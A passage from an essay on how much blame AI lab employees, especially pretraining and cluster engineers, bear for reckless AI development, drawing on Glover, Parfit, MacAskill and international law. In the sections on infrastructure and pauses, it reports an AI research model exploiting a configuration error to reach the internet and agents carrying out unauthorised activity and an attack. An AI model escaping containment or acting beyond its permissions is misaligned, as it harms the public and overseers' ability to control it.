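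Some staff have said explicitly how large they think the risk is. At Anthropic, Evan Hubinger leads alignment science, which is research on making AI systems behave as people intend. In September 2026 he wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", and put the chance above 10% within the next decade. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, reports Hubinger as saying that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and isn't clearly on track to get one. Hubinger's colleague Samuel Marks, speaking for himself, said that more senior employees are more concerned. He thinks the companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible rivals.

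Hubinger's "we" can't stand for everyone at Anthropic, and the people who speak publicly are a selected group. Smartmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* describes video interviews with twelve current and former lab staff by Palisade Research, a non-profit. Palisade found them through its own contacts and acknowledges that safety teams are overrepresented. A broader December 2024 survey by the research group AI Impacts produced a median estimate of a 10% chance of human extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment, but only about a tenth of the people it approached replied. Hubinger's figure is therefore not eccentric, though it's unclear how many cluster engineers or salespeople would give a similar one.

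Believing that the risk is high doesn't show that a person is willing to take it. In the Palisade interviews, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the risk of extinction at 10% or more and said he would leave if he did not believe his work directly reduced it. Goedecke, a software engineer and blogger, gives another reason why people who fear extinction work in AI. Many researchers think humanity can survive in the long run only with the help of superintelligent AI, so they see refusing to build it as dangerous too.

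The New York interviews include more sceptical accounts of this reasoning. Jeff Wu, who worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, said that OpenAI dwelt on the benefits and so had to play down the most extreme risks, while Anthropic emphasised the dangers but had to portray its competitors as villains, and that both companies concluded they should keep building. Kokotajlo called this a moral debt, because a lab gains power by advancing a technology it considers dangerous and promises to do good with that power later. An employee who accepts this reasoning shares the executives' willingness to take risks now, even if her hopes for the future are decent.

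It is less clear whether she is more to blame than a colleague who rejects the bargain and stays for the money. Suppose both did the same work on a reckless training run, and each contributed 0.5 to a wrong of badness 0.8. The colleague believes the run is wrong, so his responsibility is 1. He doesn't share the executives' willingness to take the risk, so his blame is 0.4. She sincerely believes the run is justified. If that mistake reduces her responsibility to 0.6, the first half of her score is 0.24. If she shares the executives' willingness to a degree of 0.5, that adds 0.3, and her total of 0.54 makes her more to blame than he is. If she shares it only to a degree of 0.2, her total is 0.36 and he is more to blame.

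Their ranking depends on how far an honest mistake excuses her and whether his disapproval should count for much when he keeps doing the work. Many people would think worse of him because he acts against his own judgement for pay.

### Ignorance as a defence

Someone who neither knew nor could have known that she was helping to do wrong isn't to blame for it. Specialisation sometimes supports this defence. An engineer who replaces faulty network equipment may have no idea what the evaluators found last week, and a company can divide its work so that few people see the whole. But specialisation can't explain ignorance of the general danger, since staff can read what their chief executive has published without seeing another team's files. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in 2023 that AI could "cause grievous harm to the world".

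For the same reason, secrecy is a weak excuse. Ian Krietzberg, an AI correspondent at Puck News, criticised Coxon in Fortune (2026) for revealing no non-public information and no specific wrongdoing. If he is right, the general risk was already public, and staff can't claim that the company hid it from them. But his criticism also helps the staff, because knowing that AI could be dangerous is different from knowing that a particular release is reckless, and Coxon's warnings gave colleagues no new evidence that any release was reckless.

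Deference is more plausible, because nobody in a company of thousands can check every decision. Coxon said in the New York interview that his work at first felt like other mathematical research, and that he thought he could leave the strategic and philosophical questions to others. Executives at OpenAI and Anthropic have reassured people that more capable models tend to follow users' intentions better, so a junior employee who thought that progress and safety go together could find support for that view from senior staff.

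By September 2026 senior staff at OpenAI sounded much less reassuring. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that "racing forward at all costs seems absurd" to anyone who takes in the stakes. Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026) quotes its vice-president of research, Aidan Clark, asking himself for the first time "if things are moving too fast". If Marks is right that concern rises with seniority, a junior employee who trusts her superiors' judgement has reason to worry more. She also needs someone suitable to defer to, and Robinson wrote that, as far as he knew, he never met a colleague at OpenAI with experience of making aircraft or nuclear reactors safe.

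Critics make a stronger accusation, that lab staff are wilfully ignorant. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the US Supreme Court held that a person is wilfully blind to a fact only if they believe it is highly probable and deliberately avoid learning it. The company in that case had copied a rival's deep fryer, then hired a lawyer to check for patents without telling him about the copying. Failing to investigate may be negligent or even reckless, but it does not meet this test on its own.

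The case against lab staff is that they are intelligent, have heard the arguments about catastrophic risk many times, and have strong financial reasons not to examine them. Most people also fail to think hard about the effects of their work, but their work can't do comparable damage. Someone who seeks a powerful position should also take more care over how she uses it.

Defenders of the staff reply that disagreeing with an argument is different from avoiding it. An engineer who has read the warnings and concluded that her lab makes the world safer may be badly wrong, but she hasn't ignored the evidence. Many others probably have a vague belief that they are doing good and have never tested it. That is a common moral failing, closer to negligence than to wilful blindness.

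The defenders seem right that the charge doesn't fit lab staff as a group. It fits Hubinger and Marks especially badly, since they have stated the danger in public and so need to justify continuing to work there rather than plead ignorance. The charge fits better when someone avoids a particular piece of information. Suppose a product manager believes it is highly probable that a chatbot is harming teenagers, and asks the data team to stop sending her the complaint figures so that she never finds out for certain. She meets both of the Supreme Court's conditions, and not knowing the exact numbers shouldn't reduce her responsibility.

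## Does it matter that someone else would do the job?

An employee who cannot plead ignorance may argue that refusing would have changed nothing. One version of this, the argument from replaceability, is that the lab would have hired someone else to do the same work. Another, the argument from overdetermination, is that rival labs would have caused the same harm even if her own lab had not.

Whether a lab could replace a worker is a separate question from whether another company would cause the same harm. Suppose only one engineer at a lab can diagnose a fault that keeps stopping its training run, while a competitor is about to finish an equally dangerous model. The lab can't replace him, but the danger to the public hardly depends on him. By contrast, a lab might be able to fill a salesperson's post in weeks, even though no other company sells the product that is harming its users.

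The strength of this defence also depends on which wrong is at issue. Several labs may be capable of recklessly exposing the public to a catastrophe, so an employee who contributed to that could argue that a rival would have done it anyway. A lobbyist who misleads a committee can't make that argument, because the lie was his own company's. He can only say that the company would have sent someone else to tell it.

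### The case for discounting blame

The philosopher Jonathan Glover's *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975) begins with a scientist who takes a job improving chemical and biological weapons. The scientist admits that it would be better if his country did no such research, but says, correctly, that someone else will do it if he doesn't. Glover expected most people to distrust this argument, since there is always somebody willing to work as a hired killer or run a gas chamber. He also thought that anyone who judges acts mainly by their consequences would find it very hard to refute.

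The best-known example of the problem is in Williams (1973), *Utilitarianism: For and Against*. George, a chemist with small children, can't find work. An older colleague can get him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical warfare, which George opposes. If George refuses, the job will go to someone who would pursue the research with much more zeal, so his refusal would speed up the work he objects to.

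In *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, MacAskill (2013) turned this reasoning into a method for comparing careers. If a charity worker saves ten lives a week and her replacement would have saved nine, the difference she makes is one life a week. MacAskill applied the same method to harm, using the example of Sophie, who becomes an engineer at a petrochemical company so that she can give much of her pay to charity. The company's emissions slightly harm everyone in the world, but plenty of people want her job, and she will probably cause no more emissions than whoever would have taken it. Her accepting the job therefore leaves nobody worse off, and her donations help the people who receive them. MacAskill concludes that even those whom climate change hurts most would ask her to take the job if they knew the facts.

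This reasoning depends on the same people suffering whether or not Sophie takes the job. MacAskill recognizes that it doesn't apply to a financial trader, who makes different trades than her replacement would and so harms different people. He defends the trader by arguing instead that the harm is an unintended side effect of a much larger good. Jobs at a lab differ in a similar way. A catastrophe could threaten everyone whichever company caused it, so an engineer working on a dangerous model is more like Sophie. A product manager is more like the trader, because another manager's chatbot would probably have harmed different teenagers.

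MacAskill's real-life example is Oskar Schindler, who ran munitions factories for the Nazis and used the money to buy the lives of 1,200 Jews. Schindler deliberately ran the factories less efficiently than someone else would have, so an employee who does her job well can't use his excuse. Labs try to hire the best candidate for each post, and if the work is harmful, the best candidate will usually do more harm than the runner-up. MacAskill's figures of ten and nine then count against the person who took the job.

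His conclusions are also too narrow to give lab staff the defence they would need. He asked which career an altruist has most reason to choose, and he excluded "reprehensible" careers such as contract killing and guarding a concentration camp. An engineer who takes a harmful job and keeps the salary can't claim that donations make up for the harm.

80,000 Hours' *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015) is a partial retreat by the careers charity that MacAskill co-founded. The charity apologised for having sometimes given a misleadingly simple account of replaceability and for using it as a partial defence of potentially harmful jobs. It still held that a person's true impact is smaller than it appears. But a job that appears to do a great deal of harm could still do a great deal if its true impact were half as large. The charity added that most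 moral theories that consider more than consequences forbid harming someone even if the harm would happen anyway. For example, it is wrong to shoot a man even if a hitman is about to shoot him.

### Side effects and integrity

Glover replied to the weapons scientist that "someone else will do it" covers only one consequence of the scientist's choice. If he turns the job down, he might do useful research that the other applicants would never have chosen. Refusing on moral grounds may also slightly lower the standing of weapons work among his colleagues, whereas a rejected applicant would only complain about the lack of jobs. He could also campaign against the research without looking like a hypocrite.

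The scientist could instead take the job and work slowly, doing just enough to avoid dismissal. This is the closest most employees could come to Schindler's approach, but Glover doubted that it is stable. Someone who deceives his employer every day may find it hard not to deceive other people too, and may come to despise himself. A lab engineer who secretly does poor work on a safety-critical system could also cause an accident.

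Glover conceded that side effects won't always settle the matter, since an obscure scientist with a large family and no other prospects might do more good by accepting the job. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of course notes on Glover's essay, warns that people might use specious arguments to rationalise terrible behaviour if they believed that acts which make no difference are permissible. Lab staff whose pay depends on staying have a reason to overestimate how easily the company could replace them.

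Williams also thought George should refuse, but for a different reason. George has built his life partly around certain commitments. If he must drop them whenever other people's plans change which choice has the best results, his own convictions become just one more factor in the calculation. Williams called this an attack on George's integrity. He didn't think integrity always outweighs the consequences. In his companion case, a captain will shoot twenty prisoners unless a traveller, Jim, shoots one of them, and Williams supposed that Jim should probably do it.

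Glover replied that refusing can be a way of protecting one's own moral purity at other people's expense. He also distinguished judging an act from judging the person who does it. We can admire someone who can't bring himself to build weapons and still think he decided wrongly. Conversely, taking a harmful job may add nothing to the harm but still show that the person doesn't care who gets hurt, and blame is partly a response to that attitude.

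Considerations of integrity apply only to people who have the relevant commitment, as MacAskill pointed out. They give a reason to leave to a researcher who thinks her lab is reckless, but not to a salesperson who has never worried about the product, and his lack of worry doesn't seem to make him less to blame. Integrity therefore helps more with deciding whether to take a job than with judging how much blame goes with it.

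### Harm that people do together

Some employees offer a related excuse, that their part was too small to matter. Glover answered it with a story in which a hundred armed bandits raid a village and each takes one villager's lunch of a hundred beans. A week later they have moral doubts, so each bandit instead takes one bean from every plate. No villager could notice the loss of one bean, so each bandit believes he harmed nobody, but the villagers have still lost their lunch. Glover concluded that if a hundred acts like mine produce a noticeable harm, I have caused a hundredth of it. An engineer who brings a reckless release forward by an hour can't dismiss that hour as negligible if hundreds of colleagues did the same.

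Each bandit's theft left the villagers with one bean fewer, so the bean case doesn't refute the argument from replaceability. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) discusses cases in which no single act makes even that much difference. In one, X tricks me into drinking a poison that will kill me within minutes, but Y kills me before it works. If either had done nothing, the other would still have killed me. So neither made me worse off, yet both plainly acted wrongly. Parfit argues that they harmed me together, because I would have lived if both had acted differently.

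Parfit needed a way to keep bystanders out of the group, because the victim would also have lived if X, Y and Fred Astaire had all acted differently. He counted only the smallest group whose members could have saved the victim by all acting differently, which leaves Astaire out.

A third case shows a limit of the principle. X has poisoned me as before, and Y saves your life in the only way possible, which also kills me at once, without pain. Parfit thinks Y acted rightly and X alone is my murderer. Y would not have killed me if X had not already made my death certain, so X's choice alone decided whether I died.

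Two labs that each recklessly release a dangerous model, when either release would have been enough to cause the harm, are like X and the first Y. Neither can use the other's release as an excuse. To be like the second Y, a lab has to show that its rival had already made the harm unavoidable and that its own release did some great good that nobody could have achieved otherwise. Saying that it is racing only because others are establishes neither point. If each of two labs would stop as soon as the other did, either could end the race by credibly stopping first, so neither can truthfully say that the race would go on without it.

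Joe Carlsmith, who left the funder Open Philanthropy to help design the character of Anthropic's model Claude, compared the AI landscape with and without Anthropic and felt worse about the one without it. He weighed the good a frontier company can do, such as sharing evidence of danger, against Anthropic's marginal effect in speeding up the AI race, and was less sure of the answer than he would have liked. He also considered his own effect separately from the company's, because he thinks a person can rightly do safety work at a company that does more harm than good.

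Carlsmith wrote that he was especially well placed to do this work. Anyone who takes a job for that reason can't easily argue, if it goes badly, that someone else would have done it anyway, because an unusually able person would make a larger difference whether the work helps or does harm.

Parfit's smallest-group rule has a gap of its own, which he noticed. If five people stand on a platform to rescue a hundred trapped miners, and any four of them would have been enough, there is no single smallest group, so we can't use the rule to identify who saved the miners. Big engineering teams are often like this, because companies staff them so that work can continue when somebody is ill.

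### The firing squad and the NESS test

The legal scholar Richard Wright developed a test of causation in the 1980s that fills this gap, and Braham and van Hees use it in their work on responsibility in groups. The test is called NESS, short for "necessary element of a sufficient set". Under this test, an act is a cause of an outcome if it belongs to a set of conditions that were actually present and together sufficient for the outcome, and the set would not be sufficient without that act.

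Suppose five soldiers fire at a prisoner, all five bullets hit his heart, and any one of them would have killed him. The ordinary test of whether a soldier killed him is whether he would have lived if that soldier had not fired. He would have died whichever soldier held fire, so on that test nobody killed him. But the first soldier's shot and the fact that the prisoner was tied up and unprotected were together enough to kill him, even without the other four shots. Being tied up and unprotected would not have killed him on its own. The first soldier's shot was therefore a cause of his death, and the same reasoning applies to each of the other shots.

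If it takes three bullets to kill the prisoner, any soldier's shot and two of the others are enough, but those two alone are not. This is true of each soldier, so all five still caused the death. The same reasoning also solves Parfit's platform case, where each of the five people is necessary to a sufficient set of four. A soldier who unknowingly fired a blank did not cause the death, even if he meant to, because any set that was sufficient with his shot is just as sufficient without it.

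A reserve soldier who would have stepped in if the first had refused doesn't change whether the first soldier was a cause. The reserve never fired, and under the NESS test only conditions that were actually present matter. For the same reason, an applicant who would have taken an engineer's job doesn't make the engineer any less of a cause under the test.

The test is seriously limited as a way to compare jobs because it gives only a yes or a no. Almost everyone who did real work on a harmful model would pass it, from the person who ran one minor check to the person who led the project. Lepora and Goodin's idea of a potentially essential contribution allows for degrees, but it also makes replaceability matter again. Suppose a reckless training run can't go ahead unless somebody fills a certain post, and there is a 20% chance that the lab could not find a replacement in time. The post has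 a centrality of 1, but the engineer who holds it has a centrality of only 0.2.

The lower number is useful when she is deciding whether to take the job, because it estimates how likely her refusal is to stop the run. If it also determined her blame afterwards, staff would be less to blame whenever more people had applied for their jobs, and the applicants, who did nothing, would not take on the missing share. A popular lab could then make nearly all of its employees blameless by advertising widely. It seems better to assign blame by the centrality of the post, and to count her own lower number as one of her reasons for accepting the job. If she took the job to do it more carefully than the next person would have, that is a good reason, and it can outweigh some of the pro tanto blame.

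### What international courts have required

International criminal courts treat accomplices in much the same way. In 2004 the Appeals Chamber of the Yugoslavia tribunal ruled on the case of Tihomir Blaškić, a Bosnian Croat commander. It held that prosecutors don't have to prove that an accomplice's help caused the crime, or that the crime could not have happened without it. The help must have had a substantial effect on the crime. (The judges overturned most of Blaškić's convictions on other grounds.)

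The Special Court for Sierra Leone applied the standard of substantial effect to Charles Taylor, the former president of Liberia, whose conviction its Appeals Chamber upheld in 2013. Taylor had supplied arms and ammunition to rebels who murdered, raped and mutilated civilians. The rebels had other sources of weapons, but Taylor was still liable because they had relied heavily on what he provided.

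Under this standard, a helper can escape liability because her help was slight, but not simply because someone else would have given it. The rule could be harsh on people who help for good reasons, such as an aid worker who has to deal with an armed group to reach civilians. *Virtuous accomplices in international criminal law* (2019) proposes that courts address this by allowing a defence of necessity, in which a person admits the contribution and argues that it was justified. Lab staff who say they joined to reduce the danger can make a moral argument of the same form. They would then have to show what good they did, which they would not have to do if they argued only that someone else would have done the job.

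Both cases concerned help with atrocities, and neither makes ordinary work at an AI company a crime. They are useful here because the judges had to decide whether helping is excused when the same help was available elsewhere.

### How much work a refusal leaves undone

The difference a person would make still matters when she is deciding whether to take a job. Suppose an engineer turns down a post on a two-year project. The lab takes three months to find someone else, who is 5% less productive. In the remaining 21 months, the replacement does as much as the engineer would have done in 21 × 0.95 = 19.95 months. The project therefore loses 4.05 of her 24 months' work, or about 17%. The vacancy accounts for three of those months and the lower productivity for about one.

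The result depends on the deadline. If the wrong is a release planned for six months from now, the same replacement does 2.85 months' worth of work by then, leaving just over half of the six months' work undone. An engineer who leaves shortly before a reckless launch may therefore hinder it much more than one who never joined.

The amount of work lost when someone refuses a job can differ from the amount of harm avoided. On a team of 50, losing 17% of one person's work reduces the total by about a third of 1%, and colleagues may cover the gap. But if the launch needs every component, a short vacancy in one post could delay the whole project. Parfit warned against ignoring small chances when the stakes are high. A nuclear engineer may reasonably ignore a one-in-a-million chance of killing one person, but not the same chance of killing a million people. If an employee believes her lab could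 cause a catastrophe, even a very small chance that her refusal would prevent it has some weight, as does a small chance that refusing would make things worse.

The calculation also assumes that the lab has a fixed number of posts. The rapid growth of Anthropic and OpenAI shows that they can find many people, but they may be hiring everyone they consider good enough. In that case, the supposed replacement would have joined anyway, in another post, and a refusal leaves the lab one person short for the full 24 months.

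The effect of refusing a job also depends on where the replacement comes from. Todd (2012), in *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, criticised the simple comparison between a worker and her replacement because it ignores what he called the "Iteration Effect", in which the replacement leaves a vacancy in his old job, someone else fills that one, and so on. If the lab hires him from a rival lab, the rival loses some of the work instead. If he would otherwise have done safety research at a university, her refusal means that research is lost. If the person who refused then joins another frontier lab, she may cancel out most of what her refusal achieved.

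Without hiring figures for each of the four jobs, any ranking by how scarce qualified people are is partly guesswork. Few organisations train models on the largest clusters, so few people outside the labs can have learned to rescue a failing run. The group that monitored GPT-4's pretraining run was small, and if several members had left at once, they would probably have been hard to replace. Evaluation teams are also small, and their skills are rare on the job market, though a lab can use outside testers for part of the work.

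Sales skills are much more common, since many software companies employ people who can negotiate a contract or explain a product to a client. An engineer who adapts models inside a client's business may be harder to replace because she has learned how that client works. Lobbyists vary most in how easily they can be replaced. Many people can draft a comment on a bill, but if a legislator trusts a particular lobbyist, the company can't replace that trust by hiring someone else. On this rough evidence, being replaceable would reduce the complicity of ordinary sales staff most and experienced pretraining engineers least, if it reduced anyone's.

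### When staff act together

A lab that can replace one engineer in three months can't replace most of its staff in that time. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive on 17 November 2023. Within days, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter saying they might leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned and reinstated him. He was back in his job in less than a week.

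Besides the staff letter, the board faced pressure from Microsoft and other investors to bring Altman back. The staff's threat to leave was unusually credible, because Microsoft had offered them jobs and they had less to lose than people who resign usually do. Even so, the episode suggests that employees can change what a lab does. They used their leverage to restore an executive, and they could in principle use it to delay a release.

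Lab staff signed another joint letter, "Pacing the Frontier", in July 2026. The pressure such a letter puts on an employer depends on what the signatories are prepared to do if the employer ignores them. A few dozen people who run the training clusters might exert more pressure by refusing to work than several hundred people spread across the company, because they would be harder to replace and the effect would be immediate.

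An individual's excuse is also weaker if she could have acted with others. Parfit argued that a person should not only do the best she can given what everyone else is doing, but also ask whether she belongs to a group that could have produced a better outcome. If she could have persuaded the group to act, she ought to have done so. This puts more responsibility on a respected team leader than on a new recruit. The team leader can't say that her resignation would have changed nothing if ten colleagues would have followed her. If the recruit has asked around and found no support, she has done what Parfit requires, though she is still responsible for her own work.

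Glover noticed that acts that look pointless individually can reinforce each other. When a small party loses votes, people stop expecting it to win, and it loses more votes. He called these spirals and warned that nobody can predict where one will begin. Resignations can work the same way, even though the first may change nothing at the lab except how a second person thinks about leaving.

### When AI does the research

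The replacement for a lab employee may soon be a model. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Humans still supervised that work. Anthropic used its own models to rate how much Claude had done, and it has an interest in a high number because it sells Claude.

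If Claude did 26% of an engineer's job whoever held the post, the work left undone in the earlier example would fall only modestly, from 17% to about 12.5%. The 26% is a company-wide figure and may not describe any particular job. Claude could lead most of the work on some experiments but almost none of the work on repairing a cluster. The figure also doesn't measure sales or lobbying, which are not research.

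Automation could also make some people harder to replace. An engineer who directs a group of AI agents gets more done than she could alone, so more work stops if she leaves and nobody else understands what the agents are doing. She is also closer to being a plan-maker, because she decides what the agents work on and whether to accept the results. When a model takes over a junior colleague's task, one fewer person is complicit, and more of the responsibility falls on whoever gave the model the task.

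Staff would probably lose collective leverage if models kept taking over more of their work. OpenAI employees' threat to quit in 2023 was serious because the company could not function without them. A lab whose models could run its experiments for several months would have much less to fear from a walkout. An employee who plans to stay for now and refuse once the danger is clearer may find that her refusal no longer slows anything down.

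## Engineers who pretrain models and run training clusters

Large training runs break down every few hours, which is partly why experienced pretraining engineers are hard to replace. The Reflection Team's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the work in detail. Beam is the first model released by Reflection AI, a company that publishes its models' weights. The best-known labs publish much less about their runs, which probably involve the same kinds of task on a larger scale.

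### What the work consists of

Pretraining researchers decide how large a model will be and what it will learn from. A wrong guess is expensive, so Reflection's researchers tested each idea on a "ladder" of smaller models first. They fitted a curve to the results of their standard recipe:

loss = aC^b + c

Here C is the amount of computation, and loss measures how badly the model predicts text. Since b is negative, loss falls towards c as C grows. The researchers used the curve to find how much computation the standard recipe would need to match a modified recipe's loss, then divided that by the amount the modified recipe had used. If the standard recipe needs 110 units to reach a loss that the modified one reaches with 100, the ratio is 1.1. They treated differences of up to 5% as noise and kept the changes that helped reliably at every size.

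The finished model learned from 23.8 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). About 35% were code and 24% were science, engineering and mathematics. The researchers filtered out harmful content and personal information.

Infrastructure engineers then had to split the 21.9-day run across 6,144 chips. The model was far too big for one chip, so each chip did part of the calculation and constantly exchanged results with others. The engineers put the parts that exchanged the most data in the same rack, where the connections are fastest. They used 64 of the 72 chips in each rack and kept the rest as spares.

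They needed the spares because the run had 103 recoveries, about one every five hours, and a failure in the training job meant restarting all of it. Some faults were hard to notice. When a network card failed, a software bug hid the error, and the job hung until a timer shut it down. *Mycroft* (2025), a paper on diagnosing such problems, distinguishes "gray failures", in which training halts without an obvious alert, from faults that only slow it down.

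Engineers limit the damage by saving checkpoints, which are copies of everything needed to resume the run. Each full checkpoint of Beam took up 7.7 terabytes, and the system saved one every 250 steps. After a failure, training typically resumed within ten minutes but took much longer to return to full speed, so a restart delayed the run by about an hour in total. Two people were on call at any time, in 24-hour shifts, and they recorded every failure and its fix in a shared logbook.

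Other companies besides Reflection have these problems. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model, released in 2024, it had 419 unexpected failures in 54 days on 16,384 chips, according to figures cited in *MoFa* (2025). That is roughly one every three hours. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), an analysis of a much smaller cluster of 504 chips, concludes that frequent hardware failure is a basic feature of large-scale training.

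### How much of a saved day belongs to one engineer

Goodput is the fraction of a run's time spent on useful work. A 90-day run with a goodput of 90% contains 81 days of useful work. At 95%, the same work takes 81 ÷ 0.95 = 85.3 days, about 4.7 days less.

Suppose one engineer's faster fault detection accounts for two of the five percentage points. Without her work, but with everyone else's, goodput would be 93% and the run would take 87.1 days, so she saved about 1.8 days. If hers had been the only improvement, goodput would have risen from 90% to 92%, saving about two days. By either method, her share of the gain is around 40%.

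The sum works less well when improvements depend on each other. Detecting a fault quickly, for example, may be useless if the restart then crashes. If one engineer speeds up detection, another makes restarts reliable, and neither fix helps without the other, each can say that the whole 4.7 days depended on her. Their claims add up to 9.4 days, twice what they saved.

Lepora and Goodin's criteria can still apply when two people are both necessary to the same result, and one person's blame doesn't reduce the other's. So an engineer can't work out her part by dividing the days saved by the number of people on the team.

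For the last fifth of the run, engineers at Reflection relaunched training with new alert thresholds, a different checkpoint frequency and better detection of faulty hardware. Goodput rose from 73.2% to 92.3%. If the whole run had gone that well, it would have taken about 18 days instead of 22, although 1.7 of the lost days went to other uses of the cluster. The published figures don't separate the effects of the fixes, so outsiders can't tell whose work mattered most.

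Some single changes do have a large effect. One routine in Beam's software used so much of each chip that it held up communication between chips. Replacing it cut the time per step by 10%. In the 90-day example, with goodput still at 90%, that change would save nine days. An engineer who finds an improvement like this contributes far more than someone who restarts a job on a quiet night.

Whether the days saved contribute to a wrong depends on how the company uses them. Finishing early helps a company that is recklessly racing a competitor, but if the release date is already fixed, the extra days could go to safety tests.

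### How essential and how close the work is

Keeping the cluster running is close to essential for any wrong that requires a large model, because almost every way of producing one depends on somebody detecting faults and restoring checkpoints. At Llama 3's failure rate, a run that restarted from the beginning after each fault would never get far beyond its first few hours.

The on-call engineer is seldom essential, since colleagues can cover for her and software fixes many failures without her. In a later stage of Beam's training, software resolved 89 of 99 recorded failures automatically.

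Suppose that recovery software can't fix one in ten failures, and that in 5% of those, only one particular engineer could fix the fault quickly. The run then depends on her in 0.5% of failures. Over ten failures during her shifts, there is about a 5% chance that it depends on her at least once. Even then, her absence would probably delay the run rather than end it. Her contribution is potentially essential but small, while the person who wrote the recovery software may have affected nearly every restart.

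The number of steps between this work and any harm varies. After pretraining, Reflection increased the amount of text its model could handle at once, trained it for four weeks on practical tasks, added safety training, commissioned outside tests and only then released it. If a customer misuses a model like this, the pretraining engineer bears somewhat less responsibility because of these later steps, provided she could expect them to stop a bad release.

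She gets no such discount if the wrong is training the model recklessly, because the run is then the wrong itself.

An infrastructure engineer's configuration error can also lead almost directly to an intrusion by AI agents. In September 2026 an OpenAI research model exploited such an error to gain limited internet access, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI has since told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, so its engineers can no longer treat containment as a routine detail.

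### Choosing what to build and keeping it running

Pretraining researchers have a larger planning role than cluster staff. They choose the data and design, which affect what the model will be good at, while a technician who replaces a faulty cable does the same job whatever the model is learning. Reflection wanted a model for programming, and it had the model go through its collection of code 2.3 times on average. A model that writes code well is useful to software companies, but it may also help someone break into a computer system.

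Researchers can also foresee more. Beam's performance matched the prediction from the smaller models, so its designers can't say its overall quality surprised them. But a curve that predicts how well a model will guess the next piece of text doesn't predict whether it can escape from a test environment. A researcher could therefore know that the next model will be much stronger without knowing which new dangers it will bring.

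The division between the two groups is imperfect. Reflection halved one of its model's internal dimensions partly because its engineers found a fault in software that an early version relied on. Each training launch also had an owner, who coordinated preparations and checked that everything was ready. That person may work on the infrastructure team but is closer to a plan-maker than a junior researcher who tests learning rates from a list.

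Most cluster staff still have less influence over the plan than researchers who make an equally necessary contribution, and on Lepora and Goodin's account they are less to blame. The difference shrinks if the wrong is simply going ahead with a reckless run, because executives make that decision, not typical researchers or technicians.

### What a pause can undo

Pretraining is more reversible than publishing weights, and OpenAI paused training twice in 2026. OpenAI gave the background to the first pause in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August. Its agents had been involved in the attack on the AI company Hugging Face, and there was early evidence that its forthcoming model Astra had reached a critical level of hacking ability. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company had paused frontier training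 and moved resources towards safety. According to Nolan, OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than Astra ten days after the announcement.

OpenAI stopped again after the research model reached the internet in September. It had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments, and they found previously unknown flaws. The company says it fixed these, tightened its network restrictions and improved its systems for monitoring agents and shutting them down. It resumed training on 1 October, after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The company's statement mentioned restarting reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success, so it is unclear whether pretraining had stopped.

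Both pauses show that engineers can't assume a run will continue once it has begun. But the company made both decisions, so the pauses don't show that an individual engineer could have stopped anything. A pause also doesn't undo the work, because a checkpoint that allows a run to recover from a hardware failure also allows it to resume after a safety review with almost nothing lost.

The data centre and the software that detects faults and restarts jobs also remain available for the next model. Reflection was already training a larger model when it published its account of Beam. An engineer who improves a cluster may therefore contribute to runs that the company hasn't yet planned, although her responsibility for them depends on what she could foresee.

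Methods are even harder to take back. Reflection built its training software from Megatron-LM, a public system, and largely followed the Chinese company DeepSeek's design for one of the model's central parts. It has now published its own recipe and allowed anyone to use the weights. These companies chose to publish, but researchers also take what they know with them when they change employers.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in 2026 that open models lag behind the best closed ones by about four months. If so, a lab that withholds a dangerous model delays public access to similar abilities by only months. The estimate doesn't show how the developers of open models caught up, and they may have discovered the same methods independently. Even so, a researcher who develops a new training method probably has a more lasting effect than an engineer who keeps one troubled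 training run going.

### The general-purpose defence

A cluster engineer might say that she maintains machines and that other people choose what to run on them. The same chips can be used to train a dangerous model, run a safety experiment or answer customers' questions. She could compare herself to someone at an electricity company, whom nobody blames for how customers use the power.

The factual part of this defence is correct. Reflection used its training cluster for other purposes during the Beam run, and safety work can need a lot of computation. When the company enlarged the model it used for safety training from 100 billion to 501 billion parameters (the numbers that a model learns), refusals of harmless requests fell by 48.7%. Infrastructure engineers also build the barriers that contain agents.

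The comparison with electricity fails once an engineer knows which run she is serving. Reflection's on-call staff had a logbook for the job, alerts set for that stage of training and a software release prepared for it. Other uses took up only 1.7 of the 21.9 days, about 8%. An engineer in that position is adapting her work to a particular project, like the consultants who customised a database for an oppressive regime. She may, however, have a much better opinion of her project than they could have had of theirs.

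A lab may also share its cluster in a way that favours the training run. Reflection's scheduling software ranks every job and moves or interrupts lower-priority ones when a more important job needs the chips. If a lab gives safety research a low priority, the cluster is general-purpose only until the main run needs more machines. An engineer who wants to rely on this defence should know where safety work ranks.

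A cluster's good uses don't reduce an engineer's contribution to a reckless run, just as delivering meals to the sick in the morning doesn't excuse driving drunk at night. If the good and harmful uses can't be separated, the good can outweigh some of the pro tanto blame, as medical aid did in the Rwandan camps. But a lab can often separate them by cancelling the reckless run and keeping the cluster for everything else.

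The defence is strongest for staff who supply a whole site with power, cooling and working machines without particular knowledge of what runs there, and weakest for the small team assigned to a run its members believe is reckless.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

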